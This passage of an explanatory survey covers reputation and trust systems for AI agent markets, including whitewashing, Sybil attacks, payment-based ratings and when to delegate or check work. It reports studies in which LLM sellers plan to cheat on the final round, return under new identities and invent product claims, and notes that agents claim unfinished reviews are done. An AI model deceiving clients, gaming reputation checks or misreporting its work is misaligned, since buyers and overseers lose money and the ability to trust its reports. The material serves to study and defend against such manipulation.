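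The way clients chose agents affected how well the system detected bad ones. Chard and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 1 means that the system identifies every agent that always gives wrong answers and accuses nobody else. Detection was 1 when clients chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured higher scores, but 0.07 when they refused to use any agent with a score below 0.5 or with very little evidence. Once clients stop using an agent, they produce no new ratings to confirm that it is bad. They may still be safe from that agent, but an honest agent with an unlucky first rating has no way to recover. This is another reason to send a few low-risk jobs to agents with poor or missing scores.

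In Cairn's first 933 real ratings, warnings were harder to find than praise. When the researchers searched with a description of a past task, the tool used for that task appeared in the first five results 34 per cent of the time if its ratings were mostly bad, and 72 per cent of the time otherwise. So an assistant that finds no warning about B should not conclude that B is safe.

They also had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' popularity. A second model gave largely similar ratings, but both models could make the same mistakes, and nobody compared the ratings with an independent measure of quality.

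### Signs of an uninformative score

The number of ratings is a poor guide if a few reviewers wrote most of them. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) counted 980 ratings of the first 10,000 agents, from 197 addresses. One address had submitted 645 of them. A standard measure of concentration divides 1 by the sum of the squares of each reviewer's share of the ratings. The result here is at most 2.3, so the ratings were as concentrated as if two or three equally active reviewers had written them all. The assistant can make the same calculation for B alone, after grouping any reviewers that appear to have a common owner.

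The assistant should also check how many ratings refer to a particular job. If B has 300 ratings and only four come with a payment and a task, the assistant can start its beta estimate from those four. Even if all four are positive, the estimate is 0.83 and very uncertain. A payment alone is weak evidence, because B's operator could have paid itself.

Suppose B has 4.9 stars for "accounting services". Most of those ratings may come from clients who wanted receipts sorted. The assistant needs the ratings for invoice matching, preferably from clients who checked the matches. If the system cannot separate out those ratings, the assistant should treat B as having no track record and give it a trial on old invoices.

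## How reputation scores are manipulated and what resists it

B's operator can raise B's score without breaking into a registry. It can choose which jobs B does honestly, open new accounts, praise B through them, and complain about its rivals. Each tactic exploits something the scoring formula leaves out.

### Small jobs before a large one

Suppose B does 50 small jobs well and then cheats on five large ones. The beta model estimates B's reliability at 51/52, or 0.98, before the first cheat, and at 51/57, or 0.89, after the fifth. The estimate falls so little because the model counts jobs without weighting them by value. If each small job paid €20 and each large one €1,000, B earned €1,000 honestly and €5,000 by cheating, and a client that requires an estimate of at least 0.85 would still hire B.

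A client can spot this by sorting the record by value, which shows 50 successes in 50 small jobs and none in five large ones. The usual defence is to weight each job by its value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested. If €1,000 of work counts as one job, B's estimate is 0.67 after all its small jobs, 0.5 after it cheats once and 0.25 after it cheats five times. The drawback is that an honest agent that has done only small jobs looks almost unknown, and needs a client willing to take a chance on it.

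Forgetting old jobs helps less. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the five failures lower the estimate for B from 0.92 to 0.57, but 16 more small jobs bring it back above 0.85, and B can cheat again. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that an agent can exploit four kinds of trust model indefinitely by alternating good conduct with cheating. A fifth model, AER, resisted any fixed cycle because an agent needed more good conduct after each round of cheating to regain the same trust. The same rule would also require more good conduct from an honest agent whose software had failed several times.

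### Planned cheating in a simulated market

Researchers often test trust models against agents that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested five models against sellers that planned their cheating. Their simulated market ran for 1,000 days with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third cheated according to a plan. Buyers paid in advance and found out 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them. Honest sellers kept a quarter of the price as profit, while sellers who cheated sent nothing and kept the full price. Every buyer reported honestly to every other buyer, which favoured the models that used reports.

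In one model, buyers learned only from their own experience. The beta model and TRAVOS combined this with other buyers' reports, and a model by Yu and Singh had buyers ask their neighbours for opinions and referrals. Kerr and Cohen's own model, Basic Trunits, required sellers to set aside trust units in proportion to the price of each sale, and took the units away if they cheated. The table gives a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so cheating paid wherever the figure is above 100:

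| Seller's plan | Own experience only | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random half the time | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Be honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, open a new account | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Always cheat, and keep opening new accounts | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Be honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
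| Run the last three plans at once on separate accounts | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |
| Never cheat, but offer the same goods through many accounts | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |

Sellers could run several plans at once because the only loss from a failed plan was an idle account. So they did not need to know which trust model the buyers used.

TRAVOS did worse than the plain beta model against every planned attack. It gives little weight to advisers that have not yet proved accurate, which slowed the spread of warnings in a market where all the warnings were true. A TRAVOS buyer with enough experience of a seller also stops asking others, so it would not hear from them if the seller began to cheat. Basic Trunits worked well against cheating on large sales because a large sale put more units at risk. But new sellers received some units free, so a cheat could get more free units by opening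 another account.

The sellers in the last row delivered everything they sold. If ten offers have equal scores and nine come from one seller, that seller wins the sale nine times in ten. Kerr and Cohen knew of no system that could detect this. Similarly, the sellers that always cheated advertised every product, including those they could not supply, so buyers seldom found an honest seller to return to.

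Kerr and Cohen did not tune the attacks, and each figure comes from a single run, though they say that runs varied little. Planned cheats made up a third of the sellers, a large share. The experiment shows that simple tactics can exploit these weaknesses, but it does not show how much cheating a real market would have.

### Whitewashing and the cost of being new

If B has done two jobs well and eight badly, the beta model gives it a score of 0.25. A stranger gets 0.5, so B gains by coming back under a new name. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) points out that trust models tend to assume long-lived identities, an assumption that fails in real use. A client might notice that a newcomer has the same prices, wording or source of funds as an agent that has just disappeared, but a careful operator can change all of these.

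*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that newcomers have to start at a disadvantage if names are free. In its model, players meet in random pairs each period. Two cooperators gain 1 each, and two cheats gain nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gains 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but any player can freely take a new one.

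If names were permanent, players could deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous period. With free names, a player could cheat in every period and return each time as a trusted newcomer. As a remedy, Friedman and Resnick propose dues, under which a newcomer must cooperate in its first period while an established player who meets it cheats with probability q.

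The dues must make a fresh start cost more than a player gains by cheating. A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α and loses 2 if that player cheats, because it gets −1 instead of 1. An established player meets a newcomer with probability α and gains an extra 1 by cheating. In a large population, being established is therefore worth 2(1 − α)q + αq, or (2 − α)q, more per period than being new. Cheating another established player brings an extra 1 today, and the cheat is still in the game tomorrow with probability 1 − α, so cheating does not pay if

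(1 − α) × (2 − α) × q ≥ 1.

If players stay for ten periods on average, α is 0.1 and q must be at least 0.58. Because of the dues, the population's total payoff is then a fraction α/(2 − α), or about 5 per cent, below what full cooperation would bring.

Other rules can spare honest newcomers these dues, but they are fragile. For example, if everyone stopped cooperating for good as soon as anybody cheated, the threat would deter cheating, but a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no stable rule does substantially better than dues.

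Suppose B can save €50 by guessing at the hard invoices and then change its name. To deter this, a new name must cost B at least €50 through lower fees, an entry charge or a deposit, and an honest newcomer must pay it too. In Friedman and Resnick's analysis, a discount is better than a period of small jobs, because a discount passes money from the newcomer to the client, while small jobs forgo part of the benefit of working together. But their analysis assumes that all players are equally able. Real newcomers differ in ability, so a small trial also gives the client evidence of competence.

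An entry charge high enough to deter a rich cheat may also keep out a poor but honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. The person stays anonymous but cannot rejoin the market under a new pseudonym. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to sign a pseudonym for the operator, and an operator that could set up companies cheaply might still collect several.

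*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated whitewashing in a market run by language models. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 time steps. One dishonest party ran three, six or nine of the seller accounts and advertised poor cars as good ones. A seller's score was the share of favourable votes among its last ten. When one of the dishonest accounts fell below 0.3, its owner replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8. New accounts therefore had a high score without having to earn it, which made whitewashing easy.

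Karten and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as buyers, running each setting only three times. The fraudster took less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue with three dishonest accounts and 10 to 17 per cent with nine, although those nine were three quarters of all sellers. The buyers therefore avoided much of the fraud, but they also bid less often, about six times per step instead of ten. They did not consistently use seller scores, even though honest sellers had nearly perfect scores and the dishonest accounts' scores gradually fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. When the fraudster ran six accounts, instructing Gemini buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller score cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30 per cent.

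### False praise and false identities

In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many false identities to gain influence over a system. If B has two real successes and eight failures, its operator could use false identities to invent 40 more successes, raising B's beta estimate from 0.25 to 0.83. Zhang and colleagues note that one top rating can lift the median rated agent on the ERC-8004 registries above 90, for a fee of $0.0027 to $0.055 depending on the blockchain. Shared funding or identical scores may expose the false raters, but an attacker can vary both. Even when raters are weighted by their past accuracy, as in TRAVOS, a rater with no history still counts for a little, so enough new identities can outweigh an honest record.

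*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that symmetric scoring methods, a large class, cannot resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a method is *symmetric* if relabelling the agents leaves the scores unchanged, so the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are.

An attacker can copy the whole pattern of ratings. Suppose agent E has the best score in the market. B's operator creates a false copy of every agent and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now has two identical halves. A symmetric method cannot distinguish them, so must give E's copy the same score as E. B's operator owns that copy and can do business under its name. The only symmetric methods that resist this attack are useless ones, such as giving every agent the same score.

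A method that resists Sybil attacks must therefore start from agents that somebody already trusts. EigenTrust does this when it has pre-trusted agents, but that doesn't stop the attack. In the earlier example with three agents, B was pre-trusted and D scored 0.10. Suppose D creates a second identity and the two rate only each other. D's score rises to 0.21, and the two identities together hold 0.38, as much as B, although no honest agent has changed a rating. The scores rise because an inspector who follows the ratings to D now moves back and forth between the two identities until the next jump to B.

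Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric methods based on flows resist manipulation. Each agent's trust in another is like a pipe with a limited capacity. The assistant's score for B is the *maximum flow*, the most that could pass from the assistant to B through all the pipes at once. In an example like one from Zhang and colleagues, two honest agents each trust B up to €10 and nobody else trusts any of B's accounts. B can create a thousand more accounts and connect them with €1,000 pipes, but whatever reaches them still has to pass through the two €10 pipes, so none of these accounts can score more than €20. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar method that limits an attacker's false votes to the number of links between honest users and the attacker's accounts.

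The drawback is that every client sees different scores, and a good agent with no connection to the client gets no score. Flow-based methods also vary in how much protection they give. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, argue that networks whose members work for one another need stricter conditions than Cheng and Friedman's to prevent highly profitable attacks.

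### Ratings based on payments

A flow-based method needs some measure of how much agents trust one another. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments. Its dataset contains 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service as part of an ordinary web request. About 163,000 buyers paid 50,000 providers a total of $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

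To rate B for the assistant, Anduin starts with the providers the assistant already pays, finds other buyers that pay those providers, and checks which of those buyers also pay B. Each link's capacity is the amount the buyer paid the provider over the last 90 days, and B's rating is the maximum flow from the assistant to B.

Suppose the assistant has paid a bank-data service $4. One other buyer has paid $8 to the service and $8 to B, and a second has paid $1 to each. B's maximum-flow rating is $4, because the assistant's own payment limits the total. This limit makes the rating hard to inflate but often useless for choosing between candidates, since many of them reach it. Tied scores affected 78 per cent of the buyers tested.

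Ramji and colleagues therefore offer two looser versions. In the *summed* rating, each of the other buyers can use the assistant's $4 separately, so B's rating is $4 + $1 = $5. The *amplified* rating multiplies the $4 by the number of buyers that have paid both the service and B, which gives them $8 to share. The first buyer can carry all $8, so B's rating is $8.

All three ratings have the same protection against false identities. Suppose an attacker owns provider B, and no honest buyer has ever paid B. If the attacker spends m dollars at honest providers, B's rating cannot exceed m, however many accounts the attacker creates. Every route from the assistant to B must pass through one of the attacker's buyer accounts. To be on a route, that account must have paid an honest provider that the assistant uses, and it can carry no more flow than it paid. The total flow to B therefore can't exceed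 the attacker's total payments to those providers. Splitting the money among more accounts does not change that total, and payments from the attacker's accounts to B do not raise the limit.

The researchers tested the ratings on 813 buyers that later paid a provider they had never used before. These buyers had an average of about 380 candidates to choose from. The researchers measured how often a rating ranked the buyer's actual choice first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to get its own provider ranked first. For comparison, they tested a simple count of all the candidate's buyers, and *collaborative filtering*, which here counts only those of the candidate's buyers that share a provider with the assistant.

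| Rating | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of ranking first for all 813 buyers | Cost for the biggest spender alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $289 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 |
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | not given |

The amplified rating predicted choices about as well as collaborative filtering and was 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Manipulating it cost $8,259, or 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. Counting buyers appears safest only because the most popular provider had so many of them. An attacker could reach the top 25 under that method for $310, compared with $554 under the amplified rating and $50 under collaborative filtering.

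The protection is weaker when an attacker targets a single buyer. Ranking first for the biggest spender, which had paid out $12,612, would cost only $291. Ramji and colleagues count the whole payment as a loss, but the attacker receives services for it and would lose much less if it needed them anyway.

The guarantee depends on the attacker controlling no provider the buyer already uses. Suppose the assistant once paid $1 for a currency lookup, and B's operator secretly owns that service. A thousand false buyers could each pay $1 to the lookup service and $1 to B, and the operator would get back everything except the fees. At the average fee of 1.7 cents, this would cost about $34 and add $1,000 to B's summed or amplified rating. It would add at most $1 to the plain maximum-flow rating, because the assistant paid the lookup service only $1. The versions that predict buyers' choices better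 therefore fail badly when the attacker controls a provider the buyer has used, and an operator can become such a provider by first selling something cheap and useful.

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider, so it covers a fraud with no real customers but not an agent that serves clients well for months and then starts cheating. Payments are weak evidence of quality. Half of all buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. The test measured which providers buyers chose, but the data do not show whether those buyers were satisfied.

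Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer that hasn't yet paid anyone, and it can't rate a provider until a buyer connected to the client has paid it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers, which means trusting whoever compiles the list. All four researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital currency used to settle most x402 payments. Circle could profit if payment records became the basis of reputation, though anyone can check the proof and the payments are public.

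### False complaints

Complaints can be false by mistake or by design. A penalty for every complaint harms honest agents, but if a platform ignores complaints, cheats go unpunished. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a rule that tolerates a normal level of error. Each round, a seller's reputation r, between 0 and 1, falls by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of its sales that lead to complaints, τ is the tolerated share, c sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty larger for sellers with good reputations. Buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints, and the larger penalty compensates.

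In the simulation, τ was 0.075, λ was 3.6, and about 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. An honest seller would lose nothing if 5 per cent of its sales led to complaints. At 20 per cent, a seller with a reputation of 0.5 would lose 0.35c and one with a perfect reputation would lose 0.58c. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96 per cent under a beta score and 91 per cent under a strong penalty for every complaint.

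A dishonest seller could try to lie as much as possible while staying within the tolerated share. Language models instructed to do this misjudged the limit, lied too much and lost reputation. A perfectly calculating seller would stay within the limit, but could mislead only about 2 per cent of buyers, or 12.5 per cent if mistaken complaints became four times as common. The rule fails when complaints from cheated buyers are barely more frequent than mistaken ones.

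The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, and by itself hardly changed how often the models invented product features. False claims became less common when a program also added a note to the models' instructions after each fall in reputation, telling them to reconsider their recent changes. The share of added claims that were false then fell by around 60 percentage points for two open models, 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A platform can add such a note only if it controls the seller's instructions, and B's operator has no reason to allow that.

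The rule does not protect against organised false complaints. If rivals arranged ten extra complaints per 100 jobs, B's rate would rise from 5 to 15 per cent and B would lose reputation undeservedly. Signs of this would be complaints from accounts with no other history, or complaints that disagree with clients' own rechecks of B's work. Accepting complaints only from paying clients makes the attack more expensive, but excludes complaints from others who have noticed a problem.

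AgentValve, the payment network that Zhang and colleagues designed, limits this kind of damage. A complaint there permanently uses up trust along the payment's route, so an attacker could destroy trust between honest agents by paying them and then complaining. But the attacker can only send payments through honest agents if it has first paid some of them and given them good ratings, and each complaint uses up the access it gained. If routes have at most four links, €100 of such payments can destroy at most €300 of trust between honest agents.

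### The last job

An agent about to leave the market no longer needs its reputation, so no score can deter it from cheating on its final job. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sellers and ten buyers, all copies of GPT-4o, through ten rounds of trade and asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. In all five runs, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game. The rates for other strategies were 63 per cent for returning under a new identity, 43 per cent for exploiting the early rounds before ratings appeared, 23 per cent for building a record on cheap goods, and 16 per cent for exploiting delays in ratings.

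The researchers had told the sellers that their sole objective was profit and that they could advertise any quality. The answers therefore show that the model could find these weaknesses when pursuing profit, but not that it would cheat without that goal.

They then let sellers back their claims with a deposit. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, for a profit of $4. A poor one cost $2 to make, so selling it as good earned a profit of $6. A seller could add an $8 deposit, which a deceived buyer could claim by paying $1 to have the product checked. If buyers challenge such a sale with probability p, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8p, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is above one quarter. The deposit works in the last round as well as in the first because the seller has already put up the money.

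| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and optional deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of poor goods as good ones | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The comparison makes ratings look weaker than they are. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated every time, yet only 13 per cent of sales were deceptive. Deposits also did little when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war. Sellers then made 8 deceptive sales per run with deposits and 10 without.

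Suppose B would save €50 by guessing at the hard invoices. The assistant could ask B for a €200 deposit, which B would lose if caught guessing. Guessing would then lose B money on average if the assistant caught it more than one time in four. An honest B would have to tie up €200 until the assistant finished checking, and both would have to accept whoever held the money and settled disputes.

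## Deciding whether to delegate and how much to check

With eight good jobs and two bad ones on record, the assistant puts B's reliability at 0.75. Whether that is high enough depends partly on what the assistant could do instead. Suppose a batch of invoices earns the firm €10 if B matches it correctly and costs €40 if B gets it wrong. Coleman's rule requires a reliability above 0.8, but it compares delegation with doing nothing. The assistant could match the batch itself, which would be worth €2 after its own running costs. If p is B's reliability, delegating is better when

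10p − 40(1 − p) > 2,

so p must be above 0.84. More generally, if G is the gain, L the loss and v the value of the best alternative, the threshold is (L + v) / (G + L). At 0.75, delegating would lose €2.50 per batch on average, and the assistant should do the work itself.

Burnett and colleagues extend this comparison to several ways of delegating. For each candidate, the trustor calculates the expected value of delegating with and without monitoring, and with different incentives. It then compares the best result with the value of not delegating. They warn that low trust can paralyse a market by keeping everyone from delegating.

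### When a check pays for itself

Suppose the assistant can check each batch before it enters the ledger. A check costs €1 and stops nine failures in ten, and a stopped failure brings neither gain nor loss. At a reliability of 0.75, delegating with a check is worth

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 5.5.

The check therefore raises the value of delegating from −€2.50 to €5.50, above the €2 from doing the work alone. It also lowers the reliability B needs from 0.84 to 0.5.

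| B's reliability | Assistant does the work | B works unchecked | B works, assistant checks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | €2.00 | −€17.50 | €1.30 | Do the work |
| 0.75 | €2.00 | −€2.50 | €5.50 | Delegate and check |
| 0.90 | €2.00 | €5.00 | €7.60 | Delegate and check |
| 0.98 | €2.00 | €9.00 | €8.72 | Delegate unchecked |

Checking is no longer worthwhile when B fails less than once in 36 batches, which means a reliability above about 0.972. As a result, an improvement in B can lead to more mistakes in the ledger. If B's reliability is 0.97, the assistant checks its work and about 3 bad batches in 1,000 reach the ledger. If B improves to 0.98, the assistant stops checking and 20 get through, though the firm is still slightly better off on average.

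*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models workers who hand tasks to an AI system, also finds sudden jumps and attributes them to the cost of checking rather than to the particular formulas. In that model, a worker who catches an error redoes the task. If the assistant also redid rejected batches and earned its usual €2 on each, delegating with a check would be worth €5.95.

Workers in the model also choose how thoroughly to check. Suppose that catching a share s of B's failures costs s + s²/2 euros, so each additional failure caught costs more than the last. The assistant should not check if B fails less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and should catch every failure if B fails more than 5 per cent of the time. If B fails 4 per cent of the time, the assistant should catch 60 per cent of the failures.

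### What a test can tell the assistant

The same reasoning applies to single invoices. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 are blurred scans and the other 1,600 are clean, and B gets 10 per cent of the blurred ones and 1 per cent of the clean ones wrong. Each check costs 10 cents. Checks catch nine in ten wrong matches, and each wrong match that gets through costs the firm €4. Checking all the blurred invoices costs €40 and saves €144, while checking all the clean ones costs €160 and saves only about €58. The assistant should check every blurred invoice and, if its error rates are right, none of the clean ones.

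The assistant may still benefit from checking a random sample of the clean matches, in case the error rates it assumed are wrong. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that B's operator has switched to a worse model, which gets 10 per cent of the clean invoices wrong too. The assistant could check 50 clean matches for €5, and check the remaining 1,550 if it finds at least three errors. If the model is worse, the assistant will find at least three errors about 84 per cent of the time, and checking the rest will then save €403 after costs. If the model is unchanged, it will check the rest needlessly about 1 per cent of the time. The sample improves the later decision by about €33 on average, and checking it also catches a few errors directly.

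This €33 is the sample's *value of information*, which is how much better the assistant expects to do by seeing the result before deciding. If no possible result would change the decision, the information is worth nothing, no matter how much the assistant would learn about B.

One of Chu and Huang's scenarios illustrates the difference. An agent has a job of type X to assign, then one of type Y, then another of type X. Its partner may be good at one type and weak at the other. Failure on the last job would cost 12 units, while a backup that guarantees success costs 3.5. If the partner succeeds at the first X job, its chance of succeeding at the last is 73.5 per cent, even allowing for a software change between the two X jobs. Delegating then has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the backup. If the partner fails at the first job, the expected cost of delegating the last is 5.88, so the backup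 is better. Seeing the first result therefore lowers the expected cost of the last job from 3.5 to about 3.27. The result of the Y job has no value for this decision because it provides no information about the partner's skill at X.

Burnett and colleagues use a simpler formula to decide whether monitoring is worthwhile. The trustor imagines one more success and one more failure, calculates what delegating would be worth after each, and subtracts the present value from the higher of the two. If monitoring costs more than this difference, the trustor should not monitor. The formula overstates the value of monitoring for the unchecked batches above. If B had 17 good jobs and one bad one on record, delegating would be worth €5.00 now, €5.24 after another success and €2.86 after another failure. The assistant would delegate in all three cases, so the observation could not change its decision,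 but the formula gives it a value of 24 cents.

Castelfranchi and Falcone recommend that a trustor stop gathering evidence when getting more would take more effort than the improvement in the decision is worth. They describe harms from trusting too little as well as too much. A trustor that trusts too little misses good partners, checks so often that it interferes with the work, and writes rules so detailed that the trustee cannot use its own knowledge.

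### A limit on acceptable damage

Suppose the owner could save €50 a month by letting B pay suppliers from an account that holds €200,000. If B has a one in 100,000 chance of losing the whole balance in any month, the expected monthly loss is €2, so comparing averages favours giving B access. Castelfranchi and Falcone add an "acceptable damage" threshold to their model for such cases. The trustor rejects any option whose possible damage exceeds the threshold, however unlikely the damage and however large the benefit.

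The best argument for such a cap is that nobody can reliably estimate tiny probabilities. Even after 1,000 months without a loss, the beta model would still give a 1 in 1,002 chance of a loss the next month, which makes the expected loss about €200 a month instead of €2. A firm that loses all its money also can't make up for it with later savings. Economists handle this by replacing money with *utility*, a measure of how much an outcome matters, and treating bankruptcy as far worse than the money lost. But calculating expected utility still requires the probability of the loss, which the assistant doesn't know.

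The main argument against a cap is that it draws an arbitrary line. A cap of €10,000 would forbid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing €10,001, but would not by itself rule out an even chance of losing €9,999. It may also rule out every option, because the owner could also send €200,000 to the wrong account if she made the payments by hand.

The cap is more useful as a limit on B's authority than as a reason to refuse the job. The owner could let B pay from a separate account holding €5,000, so B could never lose more than that. Limiting the size of each payment would not be enough, because 20 payments of €5,000 add up to €100,000.

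A less abrupt approach is to require more confidence as the stakes rise. The expected-value threshold already does this. With the same gain of €10 and alternative worth €2, the threshold is 0.84 for a loss of €40, 0.980 for €400 and 0.998 for €4,000. A damage cap in effect raises the threshold to certainty beyond some loss. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) applies a similar idea to whether an agent has permission to act. The agent estimates the probability that an action fits the request, has enough evidence behind it, and complies with procedures and the institution's rules. The required probability stays the same or rises as the action becomes more serious. The agent acts alone when its estimate clearly meets the requirement, asks when the estimate is borderline, and otherwise refers the matter upward or does nothing.

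### From exact instructions to open goals

The assistant must also decide how precisely to instruct B. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, describe a range from *closed delegation*, in which the trustee carries out a fully specified action, to *open delegation*, in which the trustor may state only the result it wants. An instruction can also let the trustee decide whether and when to act.

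| Instruction to B | What B decides |
|---|---|
| Match each invoice to the payment with the same reference number and amount | Almost nothing |
| Match the invoices, using judgement where a reference number is missing | How to handle exceptions |
| Make the ledger balance | The whole method |
| Contact a supplier if necessary | Whether and when to act |

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that trustors often need open delegation because they lack information that the trustee will discover only during the work. For example, a customer of the bank may have paid two invoices with a single transfer. Under the first instruction, B would have to return both invoices as unmatched, but under the third it could work out that the transfer covered both. However, B could also make the ledger balance by inventing an entry for the difference. An open goal therefore requires more trust in B, and the assistant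 has to check B's method as well as the total.

A trustee can also do more than the trustor requested, or something different. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several levels of help. In *literal help*, B matches the invoices exactly as instructed. In *overhelp*, it also does something extra, such as drafting reminders for late payers. In *critical help*, it reaches the requested result by another method, perhaps matching by amount and date because the reference numbers are corrupted. In *critical overhelp*, it both changes the method and does something extra. In *hyper-critical help*, it departs from the request to protect an interest the client had not considered, perhaps by stopping the matching and reporting that 50 invoices look forged.

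The more initiative an agent has, the more likely it is to do something useful that the client didn't think of, but also to do something the client didn't want. The assistant can reduce this risk by saying which departures are acceptable. For instance, it could allow B to report suspected forgeries and propose other methods, but not to delete invoices or pay anyone.

Somebody must also decide who will check the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the trustee, a third agent, the trustor, or nobody. Agents often claim to have finished reviews when they haven't, so the assistant should not rely on B alone to check the result. A third agent is useful if it has skills the assistant lacks. It is sensible to skip the check when B is reliable enough or the stakes are low enough.

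In *weak delegation*, the trustor relies on something the trustee would do anyway, without any agreement between them. For example, the assistant might use exchange rates that a bank's agent publishes each morning. The bank's agent need not know that anyone depends on it, and it has not committed to publishing the rates in future. In *strict delegation*, the trustee knows that the trustor is relying on it and agrees to do the task. If closing the month's books depends on the bank's rates, the assistant should get the bank's agent to agree to provide them or have another source ready.

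### Matching authority to the task

The Google DeepMind framework that Tomašev and colleagues published in February 2026 uses features of a task to decide how to delegate it. They list eleven features. Six of them distinguish the matching of invoices from the payment of suppliers, or affect how the assistant should check:

| Feature | Question | Matching invoices | Paying suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
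| Verifiability | How easily can someone check the result? | Easily, against the bank file | The bank confirms the transfer, but not that the firm owed the money |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the effects? | Yes, if B works on a copy of the ledger | Often not |
| Criticality | How harmful is failure? | Moderately | Very |
| Uncertainty | How unclear are the inputs and the likely outcome? | Unclear for blurred scans | Fairly clear once the matches are right |
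| Contextuality | How much background or sensitive information does the task need? | Supplier names and prices | Bank details as well |
| Subjectivity | How far does success depend on preference? | Very little | Very little |

The others are complexity, duration, cost, the resources a task needs and the constraints on it. Tomašev and colleagues would give tasks that are hard to verify only to highly trusted agents, or pay for close oversight. If B fails at a reversible task, they would let the assistant automatically hand it to another agent. If the task is irreversible and critical, they would have the assistant stop the work or call in a person.

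Human approval does not make an action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's *autonomy* (how it shares control and review with people) from its *agency* (what its tools allow it to do), and gives five levels of each. Reversibility falls under agency. Requiring the owner's signature may prevent a payment to the wrong supplier, but it does not make the money easier to recover once it has been sent.

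If a task is too hard to check as a whole, Tomašev and colleagues would keep splitting it until someone can check each part, a rule they call *contract-first decomposition*. The assistant cannot easily check that B closed the accounts correctly, but it can compare matches with the bank file and recalculate currency conversions from published rates. Estimating how many customers will never pay would still take judgement, so the assistant might leave that to the owner. Even then, every part can pass its check while the whole is wrong. For example, B might convert every invoice correctly at the rate on the invoice date, while another agent records the payments at the rate on the payment date. The assistant therefore also needs to check how the parts fit together at the end.

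Splitting a task also creates more work, because the assistant has to negotiate, write instructions and check results for each part. Tomašev and colleagues propose a *complexity floor*, below which tasks are short and routine enough that an agent should do them itself. In the earlier example, delegating with a check was worth €3.50 more per batch than doing the work, so delegation would no longer be worthwhile if further overhead exceeded that amount.

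Monitoring can cover the result alone or the work in progress. Watching the work takes more resources, but Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential for long or critical tasks and for those in which the method matters. An open goal such as balancing the ledger would be one such task. If a stranger's agent reveals only its inputs and outputs, the assistant may have to settle for checking the result. Even when an agent shows its reasoning, they note, what it writes does not always match how it reached its answer.

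They would also give an agent more authority as its reputation rose, loosening the transaction caps and mandatory oversight they suggest for low-trust agents. For routine, reversible tasks, an agent could hold permissions permanently. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only during the job, with human approval where appropriate. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would automatically withdraw its permissions.

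An agent could exploit this arrangement by building its record on small jobs, so the assistant should raise B's limit in small steps, and only on the basis of jobs of similar value. But if withdrawal is automatic, a rival's false complaints could cut off an honest B during the month-end close.

The framework is a proposal, with no experiments testing whether it improves delegation. The firm still has to decide how much weight to give each feature and how much authority to grant at a given level of trust.

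### How well language models choose

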